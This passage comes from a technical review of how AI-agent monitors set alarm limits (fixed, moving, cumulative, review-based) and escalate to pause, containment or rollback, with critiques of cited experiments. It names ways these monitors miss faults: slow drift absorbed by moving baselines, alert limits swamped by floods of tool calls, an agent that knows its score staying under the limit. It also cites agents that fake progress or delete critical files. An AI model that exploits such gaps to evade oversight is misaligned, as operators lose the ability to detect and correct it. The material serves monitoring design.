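The first three false-alarm rates match closely. The CUSUM raises about a fifth fewer false alarms than the others, so the table slightly understates its lead on (a). The moving baseline takes 700 steps to raise an alarm on (a), barely fewer than the 725 between its false alarms, so nearly all of those detections are due to chance.

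The example also favours the fixed limit and the CUSUM, because the healthy mean is known and never changes. A moving baseline is most useful after a harmless update, which the table doesn't include. There is little evidence of how much this matters in practice, because few experiments compare the kinds of limit directly, and most of those use simulated data.

### A moving baseline combined with a joint test

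The most relevant comparison is Shukla's test of the monitor Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM). AMDM tracks about 15 measurements of an agent system, such as response time, cost and user feedback. It converts each to a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of the last 80 readings, and combines the z-scores into five broader scores: capability, robustness, safety, interaction with people, and economic impact. It raises an alarm when any of the five moves too far from its exponentially weighted baseline in either direction.

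A second test looks at all five scores together. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (S − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (S − μ),

where S is the list of current scores, μ is their running mean and Σ is their running covariance matrix, which records how they usually vary together. An alarm follows when D² exceeds 15.1, which should happen on about 1% of healthy steps if the scores are normally distributed. Suppose the scores for capability and safety have a correlation of 0.8, and on one step capability is two standard deviations above its mean while safety is two below. Neither would pass a three-sigma limit, but together they add 40 to D². If both were two standard deviations above, they would add only 4.4.

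Shukla generated artificial event logs for three kinds of office work: modernising software, checking data quality and drafting credit-risk memos. The injected problems were goal drift, safety violations, sudden negative feedback from users and spikes in cost. Each experiment ran ten times with different random seeds. For goal drift, the results were:

| Monitor | Average delay, in seconds (± standard error) | False-positive rate |
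|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 12.3 ± 1.4 | 4.5% |
| Moving baselines alone | 9.8 ± 1.1 | 2.8% |
| Joint test alone | 10.1 ± 1.3 | 3.1% |
| Both (AMDM) | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 0.9% |

AMDM was faster than the fixed limits and had fewer false alarms, so a laxer limit can't explain its speed. But moving baselines alone account for only 2.5 of the 6.7 seconds saved. If the runs were independent, that 2.5-second difference is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Adding moving baselines to the joint test saved 4.5 seconds, so the two may work better together.

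Even the 2.5 seconds may not come from moving the limit. The fixed limits applied to each measurement separately, while the moving baselines followed the five combined scores. Fifteen independent measurements with three-sigma limits on both sides would raise a false alarm on 4% of healthy steps, close to the 4.5% in the table. So the fixed limits may have done badly partly because there were so many of them. Shukla does not explain how the fixed limits were chosen.

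It is fairer to compare the monitors when each is set to catch 95% of the anomalies. The false-positive rate is then 18.6% for fixed limits, 12.2% for moving baselines alone, 10.4% for the joint test alone and 7.5% for AMDM. AMDM still has the lowest rate, but it is now two-fifths of the rate for fixed limits instead of a fifth. These rates are high. Shukla doesn't give their unit, but if 7.5% is a rate per step and the steps are independent, AMDM would interrupt 98% of healthy 50-step runs.

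This comparison does not measure detection speed. The closest thing to a matched test of speed looked at gradual drift and did not include fixed limits. In that test, AMDM caught 90% of anomalies at a 10% false-positive rate, with 22% less delay than the moving baselines alone.

The paper's figures for the size of the gain are also inconsistent. The text puts AMDM's lead over fixed limits at 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across the types of anomaly, but the table gives a lead of 6.7 seconds for goal drift. Another passage gives delays for safety violations of 4.2 seconds with AMDM and 11.7 seconds with fixed limits, a lead of 7.5 seconds.

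Shukla's data included 8,400 events from two weeks of an office assistant in production use, with anomalies labelled by two people who agreed well. The paper gives no separate detection results for those events, so the evidence for AMDM's speed comes from synthetic data.

The result is consistent with the worked example, in which a moving baseline absorbs slow drift. AMDM's baselines use the same λ of 0.25 as the example, so they would probably absorb a drift spread over hundreds of steps. The injected "goal drift" was probably closer to a sudden jump, since even the fixed limits detected it within seconds.

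### A limit that follows the volume of data

An older network security experiment planned for equal alert rates. In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) ran about 2,500 detectors on five and a half hours of artificial network traffic that included an attack. Each detector learned what was normal for one computer and gave every new event a p-value, the probability of an event at least as unusual. The system raised an alert when the p-value was at or below a limit β.

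If the detectors' models are correct, the expected number of alerts is at most β times the number of p-values. The system computed about 4,650 p-values per minute, so a budget of one alert per minute requires β = 1/4,650, or 0.000215. The adaptive version recalculates β every minute from the previous minute's volume. Unlike a moving baseline, it adjusts to the amount of data rather than to how unusual the data are.

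| Limit on the p-value | Alerts per minute | Attack events detected | False alarms per million harmless events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.003 | 14 | 7.6% | 1,500 |
| Fixed, 0.000215 | 0.64 | 0.40% | 35 |
| Adaptive, same budget | 0.43 | 0.21% | 53 |

Compared with the customary limit of 0.003, the adaptive limit lowered both detections and false alarms, as a much stricter fixed limit also did. Compared with the fixed limit for the same budget, it detected about half as many attack events and raised more false alarms. (The detection rates look worse than they were in practice, because the attack began with a burst of scanning that set off nearly 50 alerts even under the adaptive limit.)

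The paper gives the adaptive limit's precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, as 32%, compared with 86% for the fixed limit. The 32% is probably a mistake. At 0.43 alerts per minute, the adaptive limit raised about 145 alerts, and scaling from the fixed limit's results gives about 99 correct alerts and 46 false ones. Its precision would then be 68%, and 32% would be the share of alerts that were false. The adaptive limit still did worse than the fixed limit, but by much less than the paper reports.

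It did worse because traffic nearly doubled during the attack, which made the limit about twice as strict just when there was something to detect. Bridges and colleagues attribute this to how they merged the attack recording with the background traffic. The merging may explain the size of the effect, but the same thing would happen whenever a problem coincides with a busy period. They acknowledge that an attacker could flood the network on purpose to hide other events, and they suggest a separate detector for traffic volume. An alert budget for AI agents would have the same weakness if a faulty agent began making many more tool calls.

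### Adapting how often people check

An operator can also leave the alarm limit alone and change how many of the agent's tasks people audit. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated this choice over 160 periods of 32 tasks each. (This is Zilong Wang, not the author of *Nautilus Compass*.)

Each task yields 1 unit if it takes route A or 0.82 if it takes route B, minus 3 units if there is an error. Route A's error rate is normally 4%, but in the simulations with shifts it alternates between 4% and 25%. Route B's error rate is always 8%. A task on route A therefore yields an average of 0.88 units when the error rate is 4% and 0.25 when it is 25%, compared with 0.58 on route B. Only audits reveal A's errors, and their results arrive one period later. Each audit subtracts 0.20 units, and each change in the audit rate subtracts 0.50.

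The two routes are equally good when A's error rate is 14%. The adaptive rule audits 40% of tasks while the probability that the rate is above 14% is between 10% and 90%. Otherwise, it audits 2.5%.

When the error rate changed every 40 periods, the adaptive rule earned 0.0086 more per task, after all costs, than a fixed audit rate of 10% (95% interval 0.0068 to 0.0104). This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The fixed rate earned about 0.66 per task, and an operator who always knew the better route without auditing would earn 0.73, so the adaptive rule closed about an eighth of the gap between them.

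When A's error rate stayed at 4%, never auditing earned the most, 0.880 per task compared with 0.858 for the fixed 10% rate, because there was no change to detect. But when the error rate shifted every 40 periods, never auditing earned only 0.57. Regular audits therefore lose much less when the error rate is stable than they save when the agent gets worse.

The adaptive rule's advantage also depends on how much history it uses. With a steady error rate, it beat the fixed 10% rate by 0.0114 per task when it used the last 24 periods, but lost by 0.0025 when it used only six. When the error rate changed every ten periods, the adaptive rule lost by 0.0183 with a 24-period window. A window that long always includes both good and bad spells, which probably keeps the estimate near 14% and the expensive audits running. An operator would need to know roughly how fast the agent changes before choosing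 the window, but often hopes to learn this from the monitor.

Wang also tried a more elaborate rule that estimates the value of further audits before ordering them. Starting from a fairly confident assumption that A's error rate was about 5%, the rule did very well when the error rate was steady. When the error rate shifted every 40 periods, the rule earned 0.08 less per task than the fixed audit rate, about the same as never auditing, because it ordered too few audits to gather evidence against its starting assumption. A minimum audit rate would be a simple protection against this.

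In a second simulation, adaptive auditing was no faster than a fixed 30% audit rate and used about nine more audits. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes evaluations that combine cheap automatic scores with audits, whose results arrive up to ten steps late. The evaluation stops once it has enough evidence to certify a result. On average, this took 183 steps with a fixed 10% audit rate, 93 with a nominal 30% rate and 97 with an adaptive rule that audited about 40% of cases. Multiplying steps by actual audit rates gives roughly 19, 30 and 39 audits.

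### Accumulated evidence and trends

Itkin's experiment is the best-matched comparison of accumulating evidence with using a fixed limit on real model output. The CUSUM, which accumulates evidence, was slightly faster than a fixed limit on the same score but caught fewer onsets. Dubey's agent runs showed a clearer benefit from accumulating evidence, while *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* found that fixed limits were faster. The CUSUM's fourfold lead on problem (a) is plausible for small, lasting shifts, but these experiments don't confirm a lead of that size.

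Trend-aware limits have even less evidence behind them. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose a monitor that tracks how safely an agent is operating, using an index between −1 and +1. It extrapolates the index in a straight line to predict when the agent will leave its safe region, so the software can tighten restrictions beforehand. They provide an implementation but leave quantitative tests to later work. Modgil's test on recorded coding runs covered only related triggers. None of the studies discussed so far tests a score-plus-slope limit on real language-model agents at a matched false-alarm rate.

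### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would apply every rule to the same recorded scores, so that differences in the results come from the limits. It would set each rule to the same false-alarm rate per run on one set of clean runs, then measure the rate on another set. The measurement is needed because a rate calculated from a model can be wrong. In a second experiment by Bridges and colleagues, on real office traffic, a limit that should have produced two alerts produced more than 60, because the data did not follow the assumed normal distribution. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% per run to within two percentage points takes about 460 clean runs, far more than most of these studies had.

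Some of the clean runs should include a harmless change, such as a new prompt or a model update, because handling such changes is the main reason to use a moving baseline. Too many of these runs could make a fixed limit look worse than it would be in a stable deployment, so the results for changed and unchanged runs should be separate.

Average detection delays can mislead when monitors miss different faults. Suppose one monitor catches half of all faults at the first step and misses the rest, while another catches the same half at the first step and the other half at the twentieth. The average delay is 1 step for the first monitor and 10.5 for the second, counting only the faults each one catches, even though the second is never slower to catch a fault. Reporting the share of all faults caught within 1, 5, 10, 20 and more steps avoids this problem and shows operators how many faults are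 caught early enough for them to respond.

The faults should include natural ones, because injected faults tend to be abrupt and can be easier to detect, as they were for Dubey's monitor. For natural drift, several people would have to independently mark when it began, without seeing the monitor's alarms. The runs also have to be long enough for drift to begin. Marín and Chaudhary cite simulations in which it began after a median of 73 interactions, so runs of a few dozen steps would often be too short.

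*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides one part of this, a set of 1,139 synthetic runs with a marked start and deadline for intervention. In each run, a hazard develops over several turns. In one, the agent's environment reports that some files are tagged as critical assets, which is the earliest signal. Later the agent issues a command to delete them all without confirmation, which is the last point before irreversible harm. A monitor should interrupt after the first event and before the second.

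Sixteen language models acted as monitors, reading each run turn by turn. GPT-4o had the best timing. It interrupted within the window and named the right type of risk in 41% of runs, and interrupted too early in 31%. The 16 models averaged 28% and 47% on these two measures, and fewer than 1% of their interruptions came too late. Much stronger models now exist, so these scores are probably out of date. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it produced the first version of the timing labels, although people later checked them.

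An interruption before the earliest signal is a kind of false alarm, so the results suggest that models used as judges can be far too quick to intervene. However, every run contains a hazard, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for healthy runs. The "on-time" rate is also hard to interpret, because Sun and colleagues calculate it by subtracting early and late interruptions from 100% and don't make clear where they count runs with no interruption. The models also answer only "continue" or "interrupt", so researchers can't adjust a limit to make the false-alarm rates match. If researchers recorded a numerical risk score at each turn and added healthy runs, they could use the same time markers to compare all four kinds of limit.

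## Whether a limit should learn from the agent it watches

A moving baseline adapts to a slow fault in the same way as it adapts to a harmless change. In the worked example, it took about 310 steps to raise an alarm on the slow rise in (c). By then the mean score had climbed from 0.20 to 0.82, far above the 0.45 that the sudden jump in (b) reaches. Even that alarm would depend a lot on chance, since a healthy agent has a 35% chance of a false alarm over as many steps.

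### How far the baseline lags

The exponentially weighted baseline moves a share λ of the way towards each new score. Suppose the gap between score and baseline is G, and the score then rises by b. The distance becomes G + b, and the update leaves 1 − λ of it. The gap stops growing when

G = (1 − λ)(G + b), which gives G = b(1 − λ)/λ.

With λ = 0.25, the expected gap settles at 3b. In (c), b is 0.002, so the expected gap never exceeds 0.006, however far the score rises. With the gap limit at 0.12, the drift increases the chance of an alarm per step only from 0.14% to 0.22%.

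For the expected gap to pass a limit of kσ, the score has to rise faster than

kσλ / (1 − λ)

per step. For a limit of 0.12 this is 0.04 per step, 20 times the speed of (c). A smaller λ lowers the required speed, but the baseline then takes longer to accept a harmless change. In the table, each gap limit allows about one false alarm in 740 steps.

| λ | Gap limit | Expected gap under (c), once settled | Slowest rise whose expected gap reaches the limit, per step | Steps to absorb half of a harmless jump |
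|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.040 | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.139 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 0.148 | 0.098 | 0.0030 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.0015 | 69 |

With λ = 0.02, noise often makes up the remaining distance to the limit, and the median delay on (c) is about 47 steps, only ten more than with a fixed limit of 0.35. But if the drift is ten times slower, the expected gap is just 0.01, and alarms are less than twice as frequent as on a healthy agent. The operator can choose how slow a drift must be for the baseline to hide it, but a slow enough drift will always be hidden.

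Commercial monitoring tools have the same weakness. Azure Monitor, which watches cloud services, calculates its adaptive limits from the last ten days of data. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* recommends these limits for large deviations and warns that slow changes "probably won't trigger an alert".

### A limit that followed the load

*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes a system that splits an overloaded agent into two more specialised ones. The system combines six signals, including queue length, tool errors and the variety of the agent's actions, into a single load index. It acts when the index exceeds a limit three times in a row. In the first version, the limit was the 95th percentile of all readings so far, recomputed as new ones arrived. During a long overload, the limit rose with the index, so the system never acted.

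A percentile fails here because it depends on how common high readings are. Once more than 5% of the recorded readings come from the overload, the 95th percentile lies among them, and most further overloaded readings fall below it. (A load that rose at every single reading would still have passed the limit, so the index presumably levelled off or fluctuated.)

Sidik and colleagues fixed the problem by freezing the limit at the 95th percentile of the first 20 readings. In the logged run after the fix, the overload began at reading 38 and the trigger fired at reading 41. The comparison rests on that one run, but the original failure has a simple enough mechanism that it would probably recur in any similar design.

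Twenty readings are very few for a permanent limit, though. Their 95th percentile is roughly the second-highest value. By the ranking argument for clean runs, a later healthy reading has, on average, a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding that value. Requiring three high readings in a row makes false alarms much rarer, unless high readings tend to cluster. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) cites a recommendation of at least 300 readings for a chart of individual measurements. According to the review, statistical corrections can reduce this to about 40 in some cases, but 40 won't always be enough. If the agent is already overloaded during the warm-up, the frozen limit will be too high.

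### Gradual drift against a fixed baseline

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested how well fixed baselines detect gradual drift. The agents were four robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each robot, a neural network predicted the next sensor readings, and its squared prediction error served as the score. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing error to the velocity readings for up to 700 more.

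Three kinds of detector compared the score with its values from before the drift. One smoothed the score and measured its distance from the earlier mean in standard deviations, another looked for an increase in variance, and the third checked whether individual scores exceeded the 95th or 99th percentile of the earlier ones. All three detected almost nothing below a certain drift speed and nearly every case above it. For the smoothing detector, that speed was 0.0001 to 0.001 per step on Ant, 0.0003 to 0.004 on HalfCheetah and 0.007 to 0.012 on Hopper, depending on the settings. Larger prediction networks made smaller errors but didn't change that speed, because the detector measures errors relative to their usual spread.

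Hong interprets the transition as a boundary below which the monitor treats drift as normal variation. That is true within an episode, but the boundary must depend partly on the episode's length. A drift of 0.0003 per step adds up to 0.21 over 700 steps, and a drift at half that speed would take 1,400 steps to reach the same total. A slow drift that continues will eventually stand out against a fixed baseline, but waiting longer doesn't help with a moving baseline, because the gap between the agent's behavior and the baseline has stopped growing.

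With a drift of 0.05 per step, the Hopper robot fell after 25 steps on average, before any detector fired. Hopper was unstable anyway, falling in about half of the episodes with almost no drift, but the result shows that a drift can be too fast for a detector to catch in time, as well as too slow for it to notice.

None of the detectors detected an error that oscillated with a period of 100 steps, even at the largest size tested, 0.5. This is surprising, because on HalfCheetah the most sensitive settings detected steady drifts that reached only 0.21 by the end. Hong explains that positive and negative errors cancel out over each cycle. This explanation seems incomplete, because the score is a squared error, which is never negative, and the percentile detector doesn't average over a cycle. One of Hong's comparisons also exaggerates the contrast between drift and oscillation. A steady drift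 of 0.01 per step raised the power of the error signal to 202 times its normal level, while an oscillation of size 0.01 left it at 0.8 times. But the drift had reached 7 by the end of the episode, while the oscillation never exceeded 0.01.

### Why the CUSUM's false alarms count against fixed baselines too

Hong also tried a CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of small excesses over the healthy mean. It raised false alarms in more than 95% of episodes without drift. Hong concludes that such methods are fundamentally unsuited to prediction errors, because they assume healthy scores keep the same distribution, but the network's errors vary over an episode.

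That conclusion is too strong, since a small error in the healthy mean could produce the same figure. With the worked example's bound of 5σ, a CUSUM raises a false alarm in 53% of 700-step episodes if the mean is exact, and in about 95% if the mean is too low by the typical error of an estimate from 30 scores.

The varying scores are a problem for any limit set from a short healthy period at the start. If the healthy level later moves away from that baseline, a CUSUM fails first, but a limit on single scores also becomes wrong. In Hong's tests on Walker2d, the other detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift. So a fixed baseline can cause false alarms as the agent develops normally, although it can't adapt to a fault and hide it. An operator can reduce these false alarms by calibrating on whole clean runs or giving each step number its own limit, as *Dream2Discern*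 does, but neither helps when the agent's work changes after calibration.

### Measuring from the day of admission

*From Admission to Invariants* compares a frozen reference with a moving one. Its monitor records the agent's mix of tools and depth of delegation over the first 50 steps and never updates that record. A second detector compares the mix of tools with the agent's history, using a 30-step rolling window. When the mix of tools drifted, the second detector's score peaked at 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by step 299. The paper attributes the fall to drifted behaviour entering the reference, and predicts that the score would approach zero in a long run.

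The lag formula would suggest this, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The fall lasted only 38 steps in a single simulated run, so it could be noise. The rolling score also ended above the frozen one in two of the three scenarios (0.270 against 0.217, and 0.295 against 0.213), but the two scores aren't comparable. The rolling score measures only the divergence between tool distributions, which counts for 40% of the frozen score. The rest of the frozen score depends on tool risk and delegation depth. The frozen score was much higher only when delegation drifted, which the rolling detector didn't measure.

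The frozen reference was also not especially fast. The score passed 0.20 after 80 steps of delegation drift and a little over 200 steps of the other two kinds. (The paper's figures are 50 higher because they count from the start of the run.) In six runs of an agent with scripted tool choices, the score took between 118 and 140 steps to pass 0.20. None of the three scenarios includes an agent that stays healthy, so it's unclear how many false alarms a limit of 0.20 would cause. The paper acknowledges that an agent aware of the score might be able to stay within the limit.

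### A ceiling on the moving limit

A less rigid option is to let the limit adapt within bounds. Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning to Choose*, with a system whose agents select a statistical method, write the code and run it. Checks between the agents measure how similar one agent's output is to what the previous agent asked for, and some block the handover if the similarity is too low. The required similarity adapts to recent values, but each adaptive limit can fall no more than 0.10 below its starting value. The researchers calibrate this floor on pairs of unrelated texts from the same field, so that the check never accepts a match no better than a random pairing. They also treat a requirement that falls throughout a session as a warning sign in itself.

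Without the checks, two of three runs used a different method from the one selected, and with them none of three did. The test switched all the checks off together, so it can't show how much the floor contributed.

For a deviation score, where high values are suspicious, the equivalent is a ceiling. Suppose the moving baseline in the worked example keeps its gap limit of 0.12 but also raises an alarm on any score above 0.40. The median delay on (c) falls from about 310 steps to about 60, and the ceiling itself causes a false alarm only once in 31,600 steps. But if a harmless update increases the healthy mean to 0.30, the ceiling causes a false alarm every 44 steps until someone raises it. The ceiling should therefore depend on how much deviation the operator could accept from any version of the agent, which can't be determined from recent scores.

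### Two baselines at different speeds

The operator can also compare a fast baseline with a slow one. With λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.02, the baselines lag a steady rise by 3b and 49b, so the difference between them settles at 46b, or 0.092 in (c). Both baselines are averages, so their difference is much less noisy than a single score. In (c), the expected difference exceeds three of its standard deviations (0.051) after 43 steps.

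Drift slower than about 0.0011 per step still goes undetected, but this threshold is nearly three times lower than with the slow baseline alone. After a harmless update that raises the mean by 0.10, the expected difference stays above the limit from the third step to about the 33rd. The operator therefore gets a burst of false alarms that ends by itself, which is easier to tolerate than permanent false alarms. However, a real fault of the same size would also stop raising alarms after about 33 steps.

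Delaying the baseline has a similar effect. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, propose delayed updates for industrial control charts instead of wider limits, because wider limits prevent false alarms but make real changes harder to detect. They report that the delay makes the time between false alarms more predictable and considerably improves detection. In the worked example, a baseline built only from scores at least 100 steps old would add 100 × 0.002 = 0.20 to the gap in (c), enough to raise an alarm. However, every harmless update would also look like a fault for about 100 steps.

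### Suspending updates

Many systems stop learning during an alarm. Since 2022, Azure Monitor has detected long outages and left them out of the data for its adaptive limits. According to Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022), outages used to distort the limits long afterwards.

Suspending baseline updates at the first alarm works well for a fault like (b). The baseline stays near its old level and the alarms continue, whereas the ordinary moving baseline produces only about two alarms. But a harmless jump also keeps the alarms going until someone restarts the updates, so for large changes the monitor behaves like a fixed limit. Suspension helps very little with (c), because the drift rarely causes the alarm needed to suspend updates.

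The monitor could suspend updates earlier, on weaker signs of trouble. *Cautious learning* switches between updating its estimates and holding them, depending on the state of the control chart. Choosing which data to leave out is difficult. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, point out that data from undetected faults can spoil the limits. Leaving out healthy scores because they look suspicious biases the limits in the opposite direction. If the monitor in the worked example ignored every score more than 0.05 above its baseline, it would leave out the highest healthy scores, and the baseline would fall from 0.20 to about 0.17. That error, half a standard deviation, is far too large for a CUSUM.

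### Changing the reference only after review

The remaining option, re-baselining by review, is to keep the reference fixed until a person, or a test that doesn't depend on recent scores, approves a new one. This uses information that isn't in the scores, such as whether a developer changed the prompt that morning. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) recommends renewing the reference cases whenever the prompts, tools or underlying model change. It also hides those cases from the process that produces new versions of the agent, so that the process can't tailor a version to the test.

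A reviewer can still approve a slow drift one small step at a time. Suppose the mean starts at 0.20, and the reviewer reviews (c) every 20 steps and accepts any rise of less than 0.05 since the last reference. If the mean rises by 0.04 between reviews, the reviewer approves each rise, and after ten reviews the mean is 0.60. *Certified Behavioral Retention* therefore advises tracking the change from both the previous version and a stable reference. In this example, a comparison with the original 0.20 would show a rise of 0.08 at the second review.

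The reviewer also has to check whether the agent changed. If a judge model supplies the score, an update to the judge can move every score while the agent stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. A change in the agent doesn't affect these examples, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In that case the operator should recalibrate the score and leave the agent alone.

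Review takes people's time, and a harmless update keeps raising alarms until the review is finished. Wang suggests asking users first about cases that score close to the decision boundary, and estimates that this would cut the labelling work tenfold, though no user study has tested the estimate. Operators can also schedule a review for each update they make themselves, so that unscheduled reviews are needed only for unexpected changes. Automatic learning is riskiest for unexpected changes, because nobody yet knows whether they are harmless.

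## From alarm to pause and rollback: how staged responses work

When a score rises for no known reason, the operator has to decide whether someone should investigate and whether to stop the agent in the meantime. Investigating takes someone a few minutes, while stopping the agent can ruin hours of work, so stopping should require stronger evidence.

For example, suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a review, 20 to stopping a healthy agent, and 100 to letting a fault run, and that reviewers catch half of faults in time. If p is the probability that something is wrong, the expected loss is 100p for doing nothing, 1 + 50p for a review, and 20(1 − p) for stopping. A review is then better than doing nothing once p is above 2%, and stopping is better than a review once p is above 27%. If the monitor had only one limit, at 2%, it would stop many agents that are very probably healthy. Raising that limit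 to 27% would leave the cases in between unreviewed, even though a review would reduce the expected loss.

### Two limits on one drift score

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, make a similar argument for AI agents at financial institutions. They convert the written reasoning from each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They compare the average embedding of the latest 100 runs with a reference, the average embedding of a set of validated runs. The drift score D is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction.

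If D is between a limit δ and 1.5δ, the agent gets a soft flag and keeps working while a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. If D is above 1.5δ, the agent gets a hard flag and goes into quarantine, along with every agent that depends directly or indirectly on its output. An unresolved soft flag becomes a hard flag after 2 days for the most critical agents and after 5 or 14 days for the others. A quarantined agent has to pass its full validation again before it returns.

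Because of the time limit, a shortage of reviewers can lead to wrongful stops. Suppose a bank has 40 agents in the most critical tier, each with one independent reading per day and a 5% false-alarm rate per reading. Reviewers then get two false soft flags per day on average. If flags stay open until someone resolves them and the team clears only one a day, the system will soon start quarantining healthy agents.

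To set δ for the most critical tier, Narayanan and Nagaraj draw 500 runs at random from the validated set as a stand-in for the reference, and another 100 as a stand-in for current behaviour. They compute D, repeat this 1,000 times, and choose the value that 5% of the results exceed. The sample sizes have to match those in use, because an average of fewer runs is noisier. A common shortcut is to split the 500 validated runs into halves and compare those. For a healthy agent, the expected D is proportional to

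1/n₁ + 1/n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes. This is 0.008 for two halves of 250, but 0.012 for samples of 500 and 100, so the readings in use are 50% higher on average than the ones behind the limit. The simulated embeddings have 128 dimensions, which keeps D close to its average, and the shortcut's limit is only about 1.2 times the average for the halves. By this calculation, about 94% of healthy readings would exceed the limit. The paper reports roughly 90%.

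The shortcut can also make the limit too high. For the least critical tier, which has only 50 validated runs, it gave a limit of 0.126, while matched samples gave about 0.052. As a result, an agent with injected drift received only a soft flag.

Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents. They made one fail its tests and injected drift into it and the six agents that depended on it. With matched samples, D was 3.3 to 8.3 times δ for these seven, which all got hard flags, and about 0.6 to 0.9 times δ for the ten healthy agents. No agent got a soft flag, so the simulation didn't test the stage meant for doubtful cases. By a rough calculation, drift about a fifth as large would have put the most critical agents between the two limits. The simulation also used random vectors instead of embeddings of real reasoning, and the healthy vectors always came from the same distribution. Narayanan and Nagaraj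 acknowledge that correlated or slowly changing runs could make the calibration too optimistic.

### Current, accumulated and rising deviation

The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* combines several of the ideas behind the different kinds of limit. After each step, a language model fills in a structured form about the step, for example on whether it fits the task and whether earlier observations support it. Fixed rules convert the answers into three deviations between 0 and 1, for the agent's role (r), its goal (g) and its evidence (e). The monitor then computes four quantities:

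- current deviation, u(t) = 0.34r + 0.33g + 0.33e + 0.25φ, where φ is above zero only when r, g and e all exceed 0.40;
- accumulated deviation, s(t) = 0.85s(t − 1) + u(t);
- the trend, m(t) = s(t) − s(t − 1);
- the recent average, c(t) = 0.7c(t − 1) + 0.3u(t).

If the deviation u stays constant, s approaches u/0.15, so a deviation of 0.10 eventually takes s to about 0.67. The trend m helps separate a lasting problem from a single spike, because m turns negative as soon as a quiet step follows the spike.

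At the default sensitivity of 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm when u reaches 0.75 or s reaches 0.65. A separate series of stages based on c determines the response: "justify" at 0.20, "re-anchor" at 0.65 and "contain" at 0.85. Justify is only a warning, while the other two also count as alarms. The two higher stages normally require a positive trend as well, and re-anchor also requires very low logical consistency. Re-anchor can also start when c reaches only 0.20 if the form gives a specific reason for concern, such as work that continues after the task is finished. Accumulated deviation alone can raise an alarm but cannot move the response to a higher stage.

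In one recorded run, an agent had to turn a computer's volume up to the maximum. It finished at step 4 and then carried on with plausible-looking confirmation steps.

| Step | Current deviation u | Accumulated deviation s | Trend m | Recent average c | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | allow |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | +0.47 | 0.14 | justify |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.78 | +0.31 | 0.21 | re-anchor |
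| 7 | 0.54 | 1.20 | +0.42 | 0.31 | re-anchor |

At step 5, c is still below 0.20, so the warning probably comes from the answers on the form. At step 6, c passes 0.20 while the agent is doing unnecessary work, and the two together trigger re-anchor through the shortcut. Accumulated deviation also passes 0.65 at that step, although no single step reaches the limit of 0.75.

The top of the ladder takes several steps to reach, so a single destructive command would be over before the ladder had any effect. At the largest possible deviation, 1.25 on every step, c takes three steps to pass 0.65 and four to pass 0.85. At 0.93, the deviation at the start of the drift in another published trace, c would take seven steps to pass 0.85, and the test runs averaged only 7.9 steps. Sustained work after completion can also trigger contain.

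The test used 248 recorded runs on desktop tasks, financial questions and clinical records. In the drift runs, the researchers gave the agent a misleading instruction at a known step. In the "pseudo-consistent" runs, the agent seemed to make progress but left requirements unmet, relied on weak evidence or kept working after finishing the task.

| Model that fills in the form | Drift runs caught | Pseudo-consistent runs caught | Healthy runs with a false alarm |
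|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 of 81 | 32 of 87 | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78 of 81 | 27 of 87 | 2 of 80 |

Of the 32 pseudo-consistent runs that GPT-4o helped catch, 30 were desktop tasks, where a finished task usually leaves a visible result. On financial and clinical tasks, it caught only 2 of 56. When an agent keeps checking documents, it often looks the same whether or not it still needs to, and changing the alarm limit can't fix that.

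With Qwen, the alarm came on average less than one step after the drift began, for all three types of task. This is good, but the drift was abrupt because an inserted instruction triggered it. The results cover only whether an alarm occurred, not whether the ladder chose the right response, because the monitor read recorded runs and never intervened.

### Responses between a warning and a stop

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to interrupt an agent besides blocking an action. The control system can pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the details of an action, defer the action until some condition holds, or roll back an effect. It can do this at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written.

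Narrowing permissions is especially useful when the evidence is weak. If an email agent's score is rising, the operator can remove its permission to send messages outside the company but let it keep reading and drafting. The rule can also depend on what the agent did earlier. In Tallam's example, an agent that has read confidential material may no longer send data outside. Tallam tested only the decision-making core, which took a few microseconds per decision, and left tests with live agents to later work.

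*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) also proposes graded containment, with four levels, so that an agent under suspicion can keep doing useful work. In one of the paper's examples, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds, or the monitor escalates the case. The clock starts when the monitor registers the call to the transfer tool, so the rule protects the money only if the software holds the transfer until the manager answers.

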